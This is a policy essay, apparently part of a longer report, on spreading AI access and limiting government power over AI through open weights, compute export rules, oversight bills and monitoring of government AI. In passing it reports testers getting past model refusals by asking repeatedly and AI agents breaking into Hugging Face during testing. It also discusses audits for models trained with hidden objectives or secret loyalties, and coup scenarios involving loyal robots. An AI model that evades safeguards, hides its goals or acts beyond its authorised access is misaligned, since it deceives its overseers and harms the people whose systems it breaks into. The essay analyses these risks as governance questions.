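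| Benchmarks with secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

A newspaper or an opposition party with an open-weight model is probably between four and ten months behind the best closed models on the market. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is noticeable but hardly enough to let a state dominate its citizens. The same delay would matter much more if progress sped up. A four-month lead doubles the leader's advantage in some useful ability if that ability doubles every four months, but multiplies it by 16 if the ability doubles every month. Closed models that companies have not released would widen the gap.

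Governments can still make open-weight models awkward to use and discourage the next release. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes American officials weighing procurement restrictions and security warnings against Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. In November the administration was discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of them, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

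American open-weight models have faced less government scrutiny. The White House's voluntary testing framework from August covers only closed American models with advanced hacking ability, though Xinhua reports that open ones might have to join if their abilities improve sharply. But the leading open-weight models in tests by AISI and Epoch are Chinese, so Americans who use them to be independent of Washington depend on companies that Beijing can stop from releasing models.

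### Access to models that companies run

Most people use frontier AI as customers. If a journalist can buy the same service as a ministry, the ministry has less of an advantage, even though neither has the model's weights. But the supplier can withdraw the service, and a government can press the supplier to do so.

In 2026 the strongest models stopped being available for anyone to buy. In April Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The US government was among those with early access, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards but kept Mythos 5 restricted.

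The export order then ended access for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while American companies such as Cisco kept the preview, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The public didn't get even Fable 5 back until July.

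By the middle of that month the administration was choosing which companies and agencies would receive the newest models, two people told CNBC. Developers had previously made that choice, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The group of outside testers has also narrowed. In September Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with a new model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

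Restricting release at first makes sense when a model can, for example, find flaws in banking software, because banks can fix the flaws before others exploit them. But government officials also get new models early, and they are the people wide access is supposed to restrain. For some weeks or months they have an ability that reporters, defence lawyers and foreign governments lack. Nobody has promised to keep this delay short, and the longer it lasts, the more their advantage matters.

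Access can also get worse without users noticing. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could quietly degrade a model's answers when a customer seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers complained, and the company reversed the policy. If a government persuaded a supplier to degrade the answers given to a troublesome newspaper, this would be harder to detect than a ban on the newspaper's use of AI, because the newspaper could not compare its answers with those a ministry receives.

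### Compute

Howard thought that governments could never enforce limits on compute. The chips that train models also run computer games, so he imagined gamers joining their machines over the internet to train a model together. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect did something similar on a small scale. It finished training a model with 10 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens of text, using data-centre chips in several countries. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which was by then over a year and a half old, are several hundred times higher. The approach may improve, but for now frontier training happens in huge data centres, which a state can easily find.

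Even running a published model can require more hardware than a household has. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common compressed format, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would require 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each or 44 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Smaller models fit on a single gaming card, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they trailed the frontier by a year or less. Someone who relies only on their own hardware is therefore further behind than the table suggests.

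Governments have noticed that chips are easier to control than model weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets one of these chokepoints. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Before the rule, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import.

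According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between data centres, because the rule counts the chips at all sites that work together. It also covers chips that have changed hands since the original sale, and American chips inside foreign products. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The same rule formally abolished a Biden-era export category for model weights, so Washington now focuses on chips.

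The rule does not restrict ordinary Americans, and 760 H100s is far more than a household or most university departments own. But it extends control over the sale of chips to control over who may use them through the internet, years later and in another country. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the executive branch acted without a new law. A government that wanted to keep compute from its own citizens would need different legal powers but could use much the same method. The rule could also reduce the supply of open-weight models if the Chinese companies that publish them can no longer rent enough chips to train new ones.

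### Shares for everyone

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI under government safety standards and that people all over the world be free to buy shares in them. He compares this with two alternatives, a new Manhattan Project and an international laboratory modelled on CERN. He thinks his plan is a workable compromise, particularly if AGI is near, because company law and stock markets already exist, whereas a new international body could take many years to set up. Anthropic took a small step toward wider ownership when it sold shares to the public in November.

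Broad ownership could restrain a government because seizing or crippling an AI company would then cost many investors money, including pension funds and foreign states that can retaliate. It would also help with the problem Kulveit and colleagues raised about citizens who live on state payments, because a dividend from shares that people own is harder for a minister to stop than a monthly benefit. Bostrom wants stronger international protection for investors' property for a similar reason.

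A host government could still tax the profits away, bar foreign buyers on security grounds, or take a golden share and leave other shareholders with only the dividends. Shareholders also might not object to the things liberals fear most. A contract to run a surveillance system raises a company's profits, so its owners have a financial reason to welcome it. Spreading shares thinly also tends to leave managers in charge, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed of American corporations in 1932, because no single owner has enough votes to overrule them.

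Even when shares are "open to everyone", only people with savings can buy them. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-held shares, and most people in the world own none. Dario Amodei has suggested that governments might consider "universal capital accounts", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These could give people a stake without requiring them to buy it, but a government that fills the accounts would also choose which assets they hold.

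### What if attackers gain more than defenders?

The usual objection to spreading AI is that some people will use it to attack others. The strongest evidence for this concerns hacking. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users get the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had worked backwards from such fixes to build attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

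Safeguards did little to hinder the open-weight models that AISI tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Attempting the long simulated attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's didn't get as far. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-run bank.

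Defenders can use the same models as attackers. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That seems right about hospitals, and it suggests that the balance between attack and defence depends less on who has the better model than on how fast each side can act on what the model finds.

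If wide distribution did help attackers more than defenders, the state would lose its ability to protect people, and a country could slide towards the absent Leviathan of the narrow corridor. It could then end up with the strong state that wide distribution was meant to prevent, because people who can't get treatment while their hospital's computers are down may well vote for whoever promises to monitor everyone's AI.

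In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes avoiding both outcomes by deliberately speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include air filtration and rapid vaccines against pandemics, more secure hardware and software, and encryption. He thinks places that are easy to defend can be free and decentralised, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay that way. This approach suits liberals because defences against criminals can also slow down the secret police, and they work without a central authority.

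It is hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Security fixes are meant to protect software, yet GLM-5.3 turned six of them into attacks. Defenders may also have too little time. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, which AISI regards as time for defenders with the closed models to prepare. That may be enough to repair a browser, but not to put new ventilation into every school. Somebody also has to choose which defenders get the closed models early, and in 2026 the US government began to take over that choice.

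### Dickens's gradual plan

Michael Dickens, who argued that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, has sketched a way to spread AI that tries to deal with the most obvious flaw in the idea. Whoever builds the first superintelligence has to give it away, and might decide not to. His plan has three steps:

1. Everyone gets a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
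2. Developers make a small improvement, too small for the new generation to defeat all the existing assistants combined.
3. Everyone gets the new generation, and the cycle starts again.

A developer that skipped the third step and kept the new AI for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

Suppose the leading developer has a share *s* of the world's AI compute, everyone else runs the old generation on the rest, and the developer's new generation achieves *k* times as much per chip. The developer is stronger when *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, so the plan works only while *k* is below (1 − *s*)/*s*. If the developer has 20% of the compute, *k* must be below 4. If it has half, any improvement is enough for it to win. This assumes that everyone else joins in. If the owners of only a quarter of the remaining compute are willing to fight, the limit for the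 20% developer falls from 4 to 1. The plan therefore requires spreading compute as well as giving everyone an assistant, and people must act together quickly against an opponent that might try to divide them.

Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of working. He doubts that it addresses the advantage attackers have over defenders, and would much prefer an international treaty that pauses the development of dangerous AI. One reader suggested also trying to foresee especially destructive uses of each generation of AI and delaying it until countermeasures are ready. Dickens adds that many superintelligent agents with different goals might go to war or threaten one another with terrible things, and that giving every person an assistant would do nothing for beings that can't assert their rights, such as farm animals.

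Current practice is far from the plan, under which AI should advance in small steps and those steps should be shared. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Anthropic then kept Mythos Preview from the general public.

Somebody would have to enforce those rules. Dickens accepts that his plan needs a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips and some way to shut down a party that cheats, perhaps a remote switch on every data centre. This is nearly everything a pause would need. The Internet Governance Project (2026) says the hard part of proposals to verify such limits is getting rival states to commit to an institution that could deprive them of a competitive advantage. It learned this when it tried to create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks.

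An authority that could switch off anyone's data centre would have the kind of power the plan is meant to keep from everyone. In a 2025 follow-up to his essay, Buterin proposed a switch that is harder to abuse. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't cut off an enemy's compute while keeping their own. But Dickens needs a way to stop a single cheat, which Buterin's switch could do only by shutting down everyone's chips.

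### The same model in the hands of the police

Spreading AI widely is most effective at preventing a monopoly on access. If many organisations hold models nearly as good as the government's, no official can decide which newspapers, lawyers or parties may use AI. A small group trying to seize power with a superhuman hacking system will also face opponents who can detect and resist it. Published weights are the most dependable of the four forms of distribution here because nobody can take them back, and they are most useful when people also have enough chips to run them.

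Spreading AI widely does much less to limit what a government does with its own AI. A police force can download an open-weight model too, and then it needs no contract and no supplier can refuse it. It can usually train away the model's own refusals as well, which AISI says is easy for anyone who has the weights. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a weak check, but with a published model there would have been no supplier to insist on one. The n-company calculation showed that a government is almost certain to find a willing supplier among several, and a single published model that is good enough makes its access certain.

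The police also have bank records, cameras, the legal power to arrest people and places to detain them, none of which an AI model can give to citizens. An assistant could usefully help someone wrongly suspected of a crime to find a lawyer, draft an appeal and tell the neighbours what happened, but it couldn't release them from custody. Giving every household a capable chatbot also wouldn't stop an army of obedient robots, because the households would have no robots of their own.

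## Limiting the power of governments that oversee AI companies

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and a closed system can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. So even people who want AI to spread widely have a reason to let an outsider inspect the strongest systems and stop them if necessary. That job usually falls to the government, and officials could use their access for other purposes.

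An inspector who tests whether a model can find flaws in banking software produces a list of flaws that an intelligence agency would like to have. The US government already has a standing process for deciding which flaws to report and which to keep for spying. An official who can delay a release worth billions can also ask the company to loosen its usage policy or hand over one customer's records, without mentioning the release. Nobody has shown that the June export letter was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but when an official has a broad veto, a company can never be sure whether a decision is connected to another dispute.

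### The record of secret oversight

Intelligence agencies have had this kind of access to private companies for decades. In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee under Frank Church investigated how they had used it. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters in the United States over 20 years. The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The Internal Revenue Service had opened files on more than 11,000 people and groups for political reasons.

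The committee also found that three telegraph companies had secretly given the National Security Agency millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 without a court order. By the last years of the programme, the agency's analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The senders couldn't object because they didn't know. The committee concluded that such abuses happened mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's checks and balances to intelligence work.

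In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret and usually without anyone to argue the other side. From 1979 to 2012 it received almost 34,000 applications for surveillance and refused 11. Judges rarely refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps either. The low refusal rate understates the court's scrutiny, because officials withdraw or rewrite weak applications before the judges formally decide. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that the court had required substantive changes to 24.4% of applications over three months in 2013. In 2017 it refused 26 of 1,614 applications outright and modified or partly refused another 441.

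The greater weakness is that the judges depend on what the government tells them. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. He then reviewed 29 others. The FBI couldn't find its supporting files for four, and he found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25.

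Rules on how officials may use information they have already collected also have a poor record, though it has improved recently. A court opinion published in May 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of messages collected under Section 702. One batch of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Others covered people arrested at protests in 2020. In a later case, an FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the bureau about a police chief. But in 2021 the FBI began requiring staff to opt in before a search covered this data, and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches. Searches for Americans' data fell from about three million that year to under 120,000 the next, and government reviews found that over 98% of the later searches met the required standard.

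AI companies are in a stronger position than the people in these cases. A company knows at once when the government blocks its model, and it can afford good lawyers, so a court that heard both sides would be a much better check than the surveillance court has been. The companies' customers are more like the people in these cases. A customer whose chats an inspector copied would be as unaware as the people who sent the telegrams, and neither the inspector nor the company would have much reason to tell the customer. The intelligence record is also one-sided, because it documents officials who did too much and contains little evidence of how often tight rules would stop officials from preventing a disaster.

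### The parts of an oversight scheme

A law on AI oversight has to specify what triggers oversight, who inspects, who decides, what proof they need, who hears appeals, what they publish and when the power ends. Both officials and companies can abuse each of these provisions.

A vague legal trigger lets officials act against any company they dislike. The usual one is "national security", and Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, uses the Pentagon dispute to warn about flimsy claims of this kind. A law can narrow its trigger by listing particular harms and setting how large they must be, but it will then miss any danger that nobody thought to list. Definitions are also hard to write. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents in 2022 and that the term still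 had no settled definition four years later. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development.

When a company chooses and pays its own inspectors, they have a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI auditors once there are enough of them.

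Khan suggests that the government could inspect the companies itself, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. She thinks this might be faster and harder for the industry to capture. It would also put officials inside every developer. A law could make this safer by barring inspectors from passing anything except safety findings to the police, intelligence agencies or departments that buy AI. The Section 702 record suggests that someone would have to audit compliance with such a rule, and that audits can help.

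If one official investigates a company, decides whether to block its model and can lift the block, that official can use those powers to bargain with the company. Giving the decision to a judge removes most of that bargaining power. Judges are slower and know less about AI, though, so the standard of proof they apply matters a great deal. The hearing adds little if they defer to officials who say they have secret evidence, but if they require near certainty, the government may never be able to block a model.

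Appeals have to be quick to be useful, since the June order lasted only 18 days. Customers and rivals also have to be able to appeal, because a company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next release will often prefer not to sue.

Secrecy makes informal pressure easier, but publishing the details of a dangerous ability could help attackers. As a compromise, the government could announce every block on the day it starts, with its legal basis and the general type of danger, and show the technical evidence only to the court. Officials could also be required to publish how often they ask companies to delay a model without a formal order. That count would include requests like the one OpenAI accepted in June, which otherwise leave no legal record.

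An expiry date makes officials justify a power again, but it doesn't always end the power. Collection under Section 702 has continued after the law itself expired. A safer rule would end each block automatically unless a court renewed it, and would require stronger evidence for each renewal.

### Four schemes and the power officials already use

Four schemes, three of them American proposals, fill in these parts differently. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Its chief executive went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In June, OpenAI had published the blueprint for a federal law that Khan marks up. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force. The table compares all four with the export letter of June 2026.

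| Scheme | What can trigger a block | Who inspects | Who can stop a model | Main opening for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter | An official decides that access needs a licence | Nobody has to | The Commerce Department, at once | Officials can trade the veto for concessions |
| Anthropic's draft bill | An imminent risk of mass harm from a listed cause | Evaluators whom the company may pay | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Companies can choose a lenient evaluator |
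| Amodei's outline | Training that is too risky | Outside testers, and evaluators based inside the company | The government | Evaluators learn the company's secrets, and officials can delay its next model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | A federal testing centre and private auditors | Only the company | The company can ignore the findings |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the law or a serious risk | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The Commission | One body investigates, decides and fines |

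Anthropic's draft bill sets the tightest limits on officials. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court in Washington for an order.

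The draft bill is 37 pages long, and some pages have blanks in place of penalties. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the bill requires evaluations every 180 days and that the court's first order could last 45 days. The bill sets thresholds of 10^25 training operations, which GPT-4 probably passed in 2023, and $500 million in revenue. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A company that lost would presumably appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

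A narrow power protects people only if officials can't use a broader one instead. The draft bill says that no other department, agency or officer may suspend a model. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the bill wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If Cimino is right, Commerce could lose in court and send another export letter the next day. The final wording on this point may matter more to liberals than the number of deaths in the trigger.

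Amodei's outline would give the government more power and information. It includes mandatory risk assessments and a power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators would work inside the companies with what a heading in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "employee-like access". Blocking training makes sense if a model can escape or break into other systems before its release, as the summer's incidents suggest. But it also lets officials affect what a company can build next year, which gives them more leverage than delaying a finished product. The evaluators would need limits on sharing information like those described above, particularly any evaluators from the government.

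OpenAI's blueprint takes the opposite approach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. The company would publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself what to do. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan notes that this weakens the scheme most when CAISI is busiest, and proposes a short extension instead of automatic release. She accepts that the scheme avoids having "a single government censor between a company and release", and considers this a legitimate liberal aim.

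Without a veto, officials would have much less to bargain with, but they would still learn a great deal. Under the blueprint, intelligence and defence agencies would supply staff and classified data for the evaluations, and agencies that lend staff to an inspection usually find out the results.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself and tell the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and EU courts can cancel or change the fine, but the Act has no expiry date.

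Formally, this is the broadest of the four powers, because the Commission investigates and decides without first asking a judge. But the Commission has no army, police force or spy agency, and the Act does not cover military and national security uses. A Commission inspector therefore has less use for a company's secrets than a US federal inspector does. Member states do have such agencies, however, and they advise the Commission through a joint board.

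Europe relies heavily on a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code isn't binding, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it and that they can expect "increased trust". A company could reasonably take this as a reason to sign. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about similar pressure from an American bill under which CAISI would write "voluntary" standards. It warns that procurement rules and liability law could make these standards compulsory in practice, and that nervous developers might then block lawful speech. Cato suggests making the duties content-neutral and limiting them to a list of catastrophic harms.

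Both companies' US proposals would also override some state laws. ML Strategies describes a new Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of frontier models, and Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on outside evaluation. Madison would have seen a reason to keep these rules, because a state can act when federal officials are protecting a favoured company. Khan adds the practical point that if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal testers are ready, nobody will be testing the models.

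### Powers too narrow to use

Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft as soon as they read it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim's article sets out the main complaints:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. A lawyer at LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
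- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill sets standards for evaluators and makes blocking easier. His first two complaints are easy to fix without giving officials more discretion, because licensing evaluators limits companies and a court can weigh both kinds of harm in the same hearing. Commerce's power to rewrite standards is harder to fix, because flexible rules make it easier for officials to favour one company. Khan points out that US administrative law already requires agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules, which would reduce that risk.

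Mowshowitz wants the government to take a dangerous model offline first and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He notes that American workplace safety law already lets officials get an emergency court order without warning the employer. Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does.

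Some arithmetic shows why both have a point. Suppose that blocking a model costs its maker and users $50 million a day, and that a catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage. The block is worthwhile if its chance of preventing the catastrophe is greater than its total cost divided by the damage.

| Length of block | Cost | Chance needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $350 million | 0.07% |
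| 45 days | $2.25 billion | 0.45% |
| 1 year | $18.25 billion | 3.65% |

If judges could approve a block only when catastrophe was more likely than not, they would refuse many blocks that were worth making. But officials could claim that almost any new model had a 0.07% chance of causing disaster, so a standard that low would hardly restrain them. The right standard also depends on the size of the harm. Leaving deaths aside, a 45-day block would cost more than a disaster that did $1 billion in damage, the draft's minimum, even if that disaster were certain.

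The standard of evidence should probably rise with the length of the block. A judge could approve a week's block within hours on weak evidence, after hearing only the government. The surveillance court's record shows how unreliable such one-sided hearings are, so the block should end after that week unless the government wins a second hearing with the company present. A longer block would need much better evidence. Officials could still abuse this system by requesting a week's block just before a rival's launch, or merely by threatening to. Allowing only one emergency block per model, and announcing it on the first day, would make such abuse harder to repeat.

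Other critics think that no scheme of this kind is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If he is right about how hard the problem is, a 45-day order would be far from enough. But a pause lasting years would require officials to have broader powers of inspection, which would strengthen the case for limiting how they use those powers.

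### Regulatory capture

Critics on the other side say that leading companies such as Anthropic want regulation because it will protect them, and that they frighten the public into accepting rules only they can afford to follow. The charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, as Friedman thought American railways had. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Axios reported that he later used the term for Amodei's November plan.

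In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) voices a similar suspicion but doesn't share Sacks's dislike of regulation. He welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it now wants to slow down. A slower race would benefit the leader if it kept rivals from catching up. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself.

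Anthropic's main defence is that the rules would apply only to large developers. Its June framework covered companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Those thresholds protect small start-ups, but not a company about to become a serious competitor. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million, but 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. Charging for inspections in proportion to revenue would remove much of the larger company's advantage.

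The industry could have more influence through the tests than through the law. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, and it would have to hire from them, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. Khan writes that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". Her remedies include publishing the methods, requiring independent checks, leaving the final wording to the public body, and making rules to stop former employees from judging their old companies.

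The dispute over the leaked draft complicates the charge of capture. Hashim and Mowshowitz also accuse Anthropic of putting its business first, but their complaint is that its draft gives the government too little power. Anthropic could benefit from rules that burden its rivals, but after the events of 2026 it also has good reason to fear the people who would enforce them. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a report that Anthropic objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions, and that disagreements with the company held up a bipartisan Senate bill. A company that can delay a bill because it dislikes the enforcement section has a lot of influence over its own regulation, even if its objection is reasonable.

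Sacks's objection is a good reason to distrust whoever drafts a law and to read its details closely. It is a weaker argument for having no law, because officials have already blocked two models without a new law. Capture could also become common in private negotiations like those over the June letter, since a company on good terms with the department could get gentler treatment and nobody outside would see what was agreed.

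## Limiting how governments use AI themselves

The schemes for overseeing AI companies limit what officials can do to the companies. They wouldn't stop a tax office from auditing the president's critics with a model it had bought legally, or a police force from running an open-weight model on its own computers. To prevent that, a country has to limit how its government uses AI. It can do so through the way it organises its institutions, its laws, and the training of the models that officials use.

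### Dividing control of the government's AI

Forethought's study of coups ends with rules meant to block each route to power it describes, such as robots loyal to one leader or a small group's exclusive access to superhuman AI. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) focuses on giving Congress and the courts their own AI. The last remedy in the table is Fisher's and the rest are Forethought's.

| Remedy | Abuse it would stop | How it could fail |
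|---|---|---|
| Nobody commands enough military AI for a coup | A general orders robots to occupy the legislature | The general's allies hold the other commands |
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | One developer's secretly loyal robots take over | Every supplier designed its robots with the same AI |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | A ministry adopts a model that works for someone else | Auditors can't see how the developer trained it |
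| A ban on partisan use | Officials use AI to plan the ruler's campaign | The ruler gives an official-sounding reason |
| Strategic AI shared with legislators and watchdogs | A ruler outplans everyone else | They get the model but too few chips to run it |
| AI inspectors that report to Congress | Illegal orders go unnoticed in an agency with few human staff | The ruler's party controls Congress |

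Forethought suggests two ways to divide military command. An army could keep its existing hierarchy, with junior officers each controlling a few machines and a general able to command those machines only through the officers. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several officials had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them. It also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Human soldiers, who can refuse orders, would then have to deal with any uprising.

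Having several suppliers protects the government from a treacherous developer, because the other suppliers' AI systems could resist that developer. It does much less to protect citizens from the government, which can go to another supplier if one refuses, as the Pentagon did.

Auditors need to do more than talk to a model, because its developer may have trained it to give reassuring answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Forethought wants outside auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of who changed the code. A ministry that built its own model in secret could refuse such an audit, so a legislature would have to make it a condition of using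 the model.

Forethought proposes giving legislators from every major party the same strategic AI as the head of state, and giving it to the public where that is safe. Fisher goes further and wants Congress to have as much compute as the executive branch. Congress's AI would read every instruction officials give the executive's AI, and every answer. If it found something unconstitutional, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's compute.

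Fisher illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A president tells the AI that runs the FBI to build a case against his political opponents, and it refuses because that would be illegal. He then asks it to investigate one rival for helping a foreign enemy, while a foreign government plants the evidence. This request appears legal, so the AI obeys. But Congress's AI notices that the president has named a political rival, and alerts a committee of senators.

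In the story, a refusal fails and a second safeguard catches the abuse, which is a good argument for having both. But the story relies on laws that Fisher imagined Congress would pass in 2026 and 2027, and Congress has passed nothing like them. It also relies on senators who want to restrain the president. If the president's party controlled the committee, its members could read the alert and do nothing, so the minority party would need its own right to see alerts and take them to court. A complete record of what the executive does would also attract foreign spies. Fisher answers that the AI would show people only the requests it flagged.

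Forethought hoped that contracts could include many of these rules, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, legislation looks like a safer place for them.

### What the law already requires

Many US laws that restrain officials don't mention AI but apply regardless of which tools the officials use. The Privacy Act of 1974 stops federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as which protests they attend. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law at home without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Both laws have wide exceptions. An agency may keep records on protesters as part of an authorised law enforcement activity, and the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops against what he considers a rebellion.

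Rules specific to AI come mostly from the executive branch, which can rewrite them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies how to handle "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, have people oversee it and offer a way to appeal. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and they don't cover national security systems.

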